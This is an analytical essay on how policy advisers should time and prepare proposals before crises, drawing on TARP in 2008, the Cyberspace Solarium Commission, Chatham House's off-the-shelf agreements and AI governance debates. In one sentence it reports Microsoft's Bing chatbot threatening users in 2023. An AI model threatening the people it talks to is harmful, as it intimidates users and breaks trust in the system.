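Earlier work helps most because the adviser does it while no policy window is closing. It more than triples the value and removes any reason to wait. A review clause, which makes a law expire or be re-examined at a set date, reduces the harm from mistakes, so it makes sense to spend less time avoiding them. Setting H to 0.2 is like cutting the time a harmful law stays in force from five years to one.

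Delay does more harm when there is a bad rival proposal, because an adviser who is too slow gets a harmful law instead of no law. Here, a proposal with an expected value of zero is better than no proposal, which has an expected value of −0.5.

Advisers can also use the model to decide whether to offer a proposal at all. If B and H are equal and the alternative is no law, a proposal is worth offering only if it is more likely to be sound than not. If the alternative is the bad rival, a 25 per cent chance of being sound is enough. Advisers should be careful about relying on the lower threshold, because it is usually easy to imagine a worse bill than one's own.

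### Where the model goes wrong

Windows close at varying rates, and they can reopen. A session of Congress ends on a known date, American security agencies kept buying urgently for years after 2001, and in 2026 a new AI incident revived demand every month or two. If another window is likely, the adviser loses less by missing this one and can wait longer.

The model also assumes that soundness improves with time alone. But some proposals depend on a test or technology that nobody has, and more desk work will not produce it. Suppose that desk work can never raise the chance of soundness above 80 per cent, and that an unsound law does five times as much harm as a sound one does good. The proposal would need a chance of more than 83 per cent to be worth offering, so the adviser should not offer it. The basic model never produces this result because it assumes that the work always succeeds eventually.

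Advisers may also misjudge how quickly they are improving a proposal. An adviser who believes that k, the rate of improvement, is 1 when it is really 0.5 will propose after 2.3 months, expecting a value of 0.45 but getting 0.21. The best she could have achieved was 0.27, so she loses only 0.06 by proposing at the wrong time. The rest of the gap is value she expected but could never have achieved. Legislators who relied on her estimate would still have good reason to feel misled.

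The figure for earlier work is too high because it leaves out the effort of preparing for a shock that may never come and depends on the shock being the expected one. If half of the six months' work is irrelevant, an immediate proposal is worth 0.55 instead of 0.90. That is still twice the value without preparation, so the case for drafting in advance holds, provided that real examples support it.

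### The Treasury's bank plan of 2008

*The Pre-Positioning Problem*, a blog post by gabsherm about influencing governments after an AI crisis, cites two American examples that often serve as evidence for drafting in advance. One is the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP), the $700 billion bank rescue that Congress approved in October 2008. According to the post, TARP's terms were based largely on a three-page proposal that the Treasury had drafted months before the crisis.

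The Treasury's 2008 emergency memo and its three-page bill were separate documents. Two Treasury officials, Phillip Swagel and Neel Kashkari, wrote the memo after the investment bank Bear Stearns collapsed in March 2008, to set out what to do in a worse emergency. Swagel (2009) describes its four options: the government could buy banks' bad mortgage assets, insure those assets, buy stakes in the banks, or refinance risky mortgages with a government guarantee. In Marketplace's *The man in charge of TARP* (2018), Kashkari recalled ten pages with "No details just concepts". The Treasury sent the bill to Congress on 20 September, five days after Lehman Brothers went bankrupt.

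*Break the Glass* (McCormick, 2023), an article for bank directors, makes a weaker version of the claim, saying that the memo "formed the bones" of the programme. That is a fair description of the central idea. The memo had proposed a fund of $500 billion, and Henry Paulson, the Treasury secretary, preferred to use the money to buy mortgage assets. The September bill was written to authorise those purchases.

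But almost as soon as it had the money, the Treasury dropped the idea of buying mortgage assets and decided to invest in banks instead. Jester, Nason and Norton (2018), who worked on the plan at the Treasury, give two reasons in *Recapitalizing the Banking System*. There were more than 20,000 different mortgage-backed securities, and officials probably could not have run even a test auction before December. Capital also went further, because a dollar invested in a bank could support 8 to 12 dollars of lending, while a dollar spent on assets bought only a dollar's worth. Their account and an independent study, *An Assessment of TARP Assistance to Financial Institutions* (Calomiris and Khan, 2015), both date the new plan to 13 October, ten days after the law passed.

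The early work was still useful. The memo had listed buying stakes in banks as an alternative, so officials did not have to think of it during a panic. And because Jester and his colleagues doubted the plan to buy assets, they wanted the law to give the Treasury broad authority. The final text let the Treasury buy any financial instrument if that was necessary for financial stability. Without that provision, it would have had only the asset purchase plan, which it could not carry out in time.

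The memo's weakness was that hardly anyone outside the Treasury and the Federal Reserve had criticised it. Officials saw no chance that Congress would approve such a fund in the spring, and they feared that a refusal might set off the collapse they wanted to prevent. Outsiders therefore first criticised the September bill during the panic. A clause barring courts from reviewing the secretary's decisions caused an uproar, and Swagel later called the sparse text a communications mistake. The House rejected an expanded bill on 29 September, and the stock market fell almost 9 per cent that day. Congress approved an amended version with several layers of oversight on 3 October.

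### The Cyberspace Solarium Commission

The second example better fits the definition of a pre-positioned proposal, one that people drafted and circulated before an event created demand for it. Congress set up the Cyberspace Solarium Commission to develop a strategy against cyberattacks, and the commission published 82 recommendations in March 2020. Nine months later, the public learned that hackers had broken into federal agencies through software from the company SolarWinds. gabsherm writes that a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents drew heavily on the commission's work, and that the government implemented roughly 80 per cent of the recommendations over five years.

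The 80 per cent is out of date, and it was never a count of finished measures. Ma and Montgomery (2025), in *2025 Annual Report on Implementation*, give these figures for the original 82 recommendations:

| Status | 2021 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implemented | 22% | 48% | 35% |
| Nearing or partial implementation | 13% | 32% | 34% |
| On track | 44% | 12% | 17% |
| Limited progress or significant barriers | 21% | 9% | 13% |

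The 80 per cent figure matches the total of the first two rows for 2024. By 2025 that total had fallen to about 70 per cent, and only about a third of the recommendations were fully in place. Nearly a quarter of the recommendations that had been fully implemented no longer were, partly because the Trump administration had cut staff and closed offices. Montgomery was the commission's executive director, so he had no obvious reason to understate its success.

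A proposal counts as "implemented" once a law has passed, a president has issued an order, or the government has taken some other definitive action, whether or not the measure made anyone safer. Having proposals ready helped the commission get them adopted, but did not protect them from later budget decisions.

It is also unclear how much the SolarWinds hack helped the commission's proposals become law. The commission had recommended a national law on incident reporting, so it is plausible that the hack contributed to the 2022 law, but Congress took more than a year to pass it. Another of the commission's main proposals, a national cyber director in the White House, went into the annual defence bill, which both chambers approved in December 2020, days before the hack became public. Advisers with a finished text can often use bills that pass every year instead of waiting for a disaster.

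### Agreements off the shelf

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to international rules for AI in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a report from the London think tank Chatham House. They think rivalry between the United States and China makes binding agreements almost impossible until a crisis makes doing nothing more damaging. They recommend that governments draft "off-the-shelf" agreements now. Their model is the 2016 Kigali Amendment, in which countries agreed to phase down a group of gases used in refrigeration. An American-led draft had been ready for years before governments were willing to adopt it.

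They think such a draft's scope and main obligations must be fixed, so that nobody has to negotiate them in an emergency, and that the rest should consist of modules that governments can fit to the crisis they face, with a way to amend them later. They also think existing institutions should be able to enforce it. The Treasury's experience supports the use of modules, since its officials needed a different one within ten days.

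Kigali shows that a ready draft can speed up an agreement, but that agreement did not result from a sudden shock. Wilkinson and colleagues rely on three cases of crisis. They count the response to the 2008 financial crisis as a success, because the crisis hurt all the major economies at once and existing institutions could respond. They also credit the WannaCry attack of 2017, which locked computers in about 100 countries, with strengthening national cyber agencies. They count the response to COVID-19 as a failure, because governments disputed the origin of the virus and blamed one another, and the World Health Organization had no power to enforce anything. Three cases cannot establish which conditions matter, and Wilkinson and colleagues concede that the success of the 2008 response is disputed.

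Wilkinson and colleagues also suggest that drafters leave the hardest questions, such as enforcement and who pays, until governments approve the agreement. That makes drafting easier but may defeat the purpose, because a draft without its most contested part is less ready than it looks. The unfinished annex to the pandemic agreement is an example.

### Gathering information first

Some measures are easier to get right at short notice because their purpose is to find out more. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) distinguishes substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from process rules, which govern how they go about it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is a substantive rule and requiring nutrition labels is a process rule. Knowing little about a risk can be a reason to postpone a ban, but it is a reason to require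 labels sooner.

Casper and colleagues list fifteen process measures for AI, such as requiring developers to register their most capable models, report serious incidents, and let outsiders assess the risks. By their count, in February 2025 the United States had only one fully in place, a government institute for testing AI. California has since enacted several of the measures in some form.

Casper and colleagues also attack the demand for evidence before regulating. They compare a 2024 letter from members of Congress opposing California's first AI safety bill with 1965 testimony on tobacco, in which a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action without "reasonably positive evidence". The two are hard to tell apart, and tobacco and fossil fuel companies used such language to delay regulation for decades. They add that the existing evidence on AI is skewed because companies decide what to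 disclose. For example, after Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, the company never published a report explaining why.

A demand for evidence may be an excuse for delay, but honest critics make the same demand, and the American government needed to hear it before it bought puffer machines and an unfinished anthrax vaccine. One way to tell the difference is to ask critics what evidence would be enough and whether they support collecting it. Someone who opposes both a rule and any effort to learn whether it is needed probably just wants delay.

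Some of the people Casper and colleagues criticise do well by that test. In their main example, a 2024 article, Rishi Bommasani and sixteen others ask for a high standard of evidence only for "highly committal policy". Bommasani was later a lead writer of California's expert report, which recommended ways to collect such evidence. The two sides largely agree on what to do first, but disagree about how much more a government should do before the evidence comes in.

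Casper and colleagues underestimate how much work process rules take. Registering a model takes some paperwork, but an outside risk assessment requires trained assessors and a method they can defend. A badly written reporting duty may also yield no information, as California found after the break-in at Hugging Face. Information-gathering measures therefore need careful definitions, though a few lawyers and engineers could test those against past incidents in weeks.

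### Review clauses and separate decisions

A review clause can reduce the risk of acting quickly, but how much depends on how often the review catches bad laws. In the model, cutting the harm of an unsound law to a fifth raised the expected value from 0.27 to 0.35, assuming the review always catches a bad law. If it catches only half of them, the harm (H) is 0.6 and the expected value is 0.30.

A sunset clause can also cause a good law to lapse. If that risk reduces the law's value from 1 to 0.8, the expected value falls to 0.28, almost the same as without the clause. The danger is real for rules about rare disasters, because years without a disaster make a working rule look unnecessary.

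An expiry or review date in a law is not enough, as Congress's repeated renewals of section 215 of the PATRIOT Act showed. Someone has to collect the relevant facts from the first day, with access to secret or commercial information where necessary, and publish what they can before the vote on renewal. The date should also be late enough for results to be available. A review after six months is of little use if the first audits take two years.

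Legislators can also pass the urgent part of a proposal and leave the rest for later. Ford's officials failed to separate the two in 1976, when they tied ordering a vaccine to using it. In the bank rescue, Congress released only 350 of the 700 billion dollars at first and made the other half depend on a second vote. The Treasury then limited its first programme for banks to 250 billion dollars so that it would have money left for surprises.

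Deciding some questions now and postponing others works best when the split follows the real deadlines. The banks needed some money in October, but nobody knew yet how much they would need by spring. Postponing a question just because people disagree about it, as the pandemic negotiators did, saves time only if agreement will be easier later. For AI, a duty to report incidents could start within months while evaluators work out how to judge whether a model is safe to release.

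### Saying how sure one is

Sometimes an adviser has to offer a weak proposal because nothing better exists. She can at least say how weak it is, in terms that let officials notice when the facts change. In February 2008 Treasury economists predicted that unemployment would reach 5.5 to 6 per cent by the end of the year, or 6.5 per cent or more if the trouble in financial markets got worse than expected. They warned in the same memos that their models could not predict the worst outcomes, so officials could tell where not to trust the forecast. The rate in December was 7.2 per cent, well above the main forecast.

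Candour can also lose votes. Paulson argued publicly for buying mortgage assets, and Swagel insists that this was the real plan, not a trick to get money for something else. Swagel also says that a plan to buy stakes in banks would have won no Republican votes in the House, because it would have looked like nationalisation. But according to Jester and colleagues, Paulson had told President Bush before the final vote that buying stakes would probably be necessary. If so, members voted for a programme whose chief advocate already expected to need a different one. Perhaps the emergency justified that. An adviser who does the same for a less urgent measure will find it harder to get policymakers to listen next time.

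Raising alarm can itself do harm. Swagel thinks officials must have frightened people into spending less when they asked for the money by telling Congress that the financial system was close to collapse. He leaves open how much this contributed to the recession.

Most of the evidence on credibility comes from personal experience. Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, worked at OpenAI in 2019 when it withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, for fear of misuse. In *Import AI 375*, Clark (2024) recalls that the decision was extremely unpopular. Some critics took it for marketing, and others for the fantasy of young people who did not understand the world. He suspects it also encouraged rivals to build and release copies, partly to prove OpenAI wrong.

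Since then, Clark has made a habit of admitting doubt so that readers can see his "own confusion", as he wrote in a later issue of his newsletter. This seems to have earned him some trust. When Clark forecast in March 2025 that very powerful AI would arrive in late 2026 or early 2027, the programmer Simon Willison wrote that he usually ignored such statements from AI companies but took this one more seriously because of Clark's newsletter (Willison, in *5 Questions for Jack Clark*).

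Experiments also suggest that sources lose little trust by admitting uncertainty. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested this on 5,780 people in five studies published in 2020. Telling people that a figure was uncertain reduced their trust in its source only slightly, and mostly when the warning was in words instead of a numerical range. The participants were members of the public reading about facts such as unemployment, so a minister choosing between confident lobbyists and a doubtful scientist may react differently.

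### Declining to propose

An adviser may also conclude that no available measure is good enough, but staying silent is risky because officials who want to act will choose from whatever proposals they have. Swagel describes a case from late 2008, when the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, wanted the government to cover half of a lender's loss if a homeowner defaulted on a loan that the lender had already made easier to repay. The Treasury thought this would mainly help lenders, who would be paid only when the help to the homeowner failed. According to Swagel, Elizabeth Warren, who chaired the panel overseeing the bank rescue, admitted this in private. He believes she supported the plan in public because something had to be done and it seemed to be the only plan available.

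This account is one-sided, since it comes from an official who opposed the plan. The Treasury objected, but its economists also suggested a useful change, which was to link the payment to the fall in local house prices so that lenders would gain nothing by foreclosing. The FDIC refused the change, but the Obama administration used the idea a few months later. Repairing a rival's proposal takes less time than writing a new one, and in the model it reduces the harm done if the adviser's own proposal comes too late.

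When a proposal cannot be repaired, an adviser can explain what is missing and ask for funding to develop it. In 2023, an adviser could have told senators that nobody yet had standards for licensing AI developers and asked them to fund research on tests. An adviser could also suggest a quick trial if hospitals or agencies have one prepared, as British researchers did for COVID-19. Either request gives officials something to announce without committing them to a rule that may not work.

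### Robust ideas and confident bets

More broadly, Clark concludes from GPT-2 that experts can often foresee what a technology will make possible, but not when it will happen or how bad it will be. OpenAI had predicted that people would use language models to write misleading news, impersonate others, and produce spam and abuse. All of it happened, but mostly years later, with much better models, and so far with less effect than he had expected. Clark therefore thinks experts should promote a few ideas that are good in almost any future instead of making a "confident bet" on one.

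He also fears that governments never give back power, which is one reason he had come to doubt proposals for licensing AI developers. Rules on a particular model may also soon be pointless because training gets cheaper. He roughly estimates that training GPT-2 cost at most $100,000 in 2019 and no more than $500 five years later.

CFG's *AI Preparedness*, a report from a European think tank, follows a similar approach. It describes five possible futures, from a plateau in AI progress to systems that improve themselves, and proposes twenty policies meant to suit all of them. A list like this protects against being wrong about which future arrives, but only if that future is one of the five.

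Uncertainty about timing is also an argument against waiting. If nobody can tell when a danger will arrive, assuming it is far away is also risky. Clark wrote his essay in June 2024, and less than two years later his own company was holding back a model because of its hacking abilities. Measures that suit every possible future tend to be mild, so they may be too weak for the worst one. Clark partly concedes this, saying that significant regulation may be necessary if AI keeps improving as he expects.

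Clark's claim that power only accumulates is too strong. Biden's order on AI lasted less than fifteen months, Congress let section 215 lapse, and implementation of the Solarium Commission's measures went backwards in 2025. Governments do give up powers, though not always the ones they should. Clark still wants governments to track what AI systems can do and how they affect society, which is close to what Casper and colleagues want first. An adviser with a week to prepare could safely begin with that proposal.

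### Whether a shock will help

This preparation assumes that a shock will eventually make people want the proposal. Leicht doubts this in *Against Wake-Up Calls*, for several reasons. Safeguards may prevent small accidents until a determined group causes a very large one. Near-misses rarely make national headlines. Job losses may come too gradually to alarm anyone. If criminals use AI to attack a power grid, investigators may discover its role only after politicians have lost interest. The first big scandal might concern faked videos or unemployment, and politicians would then turn to media regulators or trade unions. Leicht also suspects that the first shock matters most, because parties then take positions they won't easily give up.

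The events of 2026 are evidence against parts of this. The break-in at Hugging Face killed nobody, but members of Congress soon cited it in support of new bills, and OpenAI disclosed its models' role within days. Legislators also revised their bills after later shocks, so the first one did not settle what they would propose. But Congress had passed none of the bills by early December, so it is too early to say that near-misses are enough to get laws passed.

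Leicht recommends building alliances with groups such as unions, and investing in ways to recognise quickly when AI has played a part in an attack or accident. Both would be worthwhile even if his doubts about shocks are wrong. Recognising AI's role quickly would also help others who are waiting for a policy window, since an incident can hardly create demand for AI rules if nobody knows AI was involved.

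Other people think research is no longer what is missing. As gabsherm writes, "The proposals exist. The positioning is what is missing." They think advocates should spend their time getting to know congressional staff and circulating short texts, as industry lobbyists already do. Some go further and say that political will is now the scarce resource. They cite the screening of synthetic DNA orders for dangerous sequences, which specialists have recommended for years but the United States had still not made compulsory by mid-2026. They also argue that politicians will not recognize an incident as a warning of a danger they have never heard of, so someone has to explain the danger to them beforehand.

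Some measures fail for lack of political will, such as the outside evaluation that New York's legislators dropped from their AI bill. But Congress had plenty of will in the summer of 2026, and its bills still had gaps that more work could have closed, such as the AI Kill Switch Act's broad exemption for tests.

Advisers can find out what is holding a measure back by supposing that everyone agreed to it tomorrow. Screening DNA orders could then begin fairly soon, because many suppliers already do it, so advisers would do better to spend their time on persuasion. A rule that allowed only safe models on the market would still have to wait until someone invented a reliable test.
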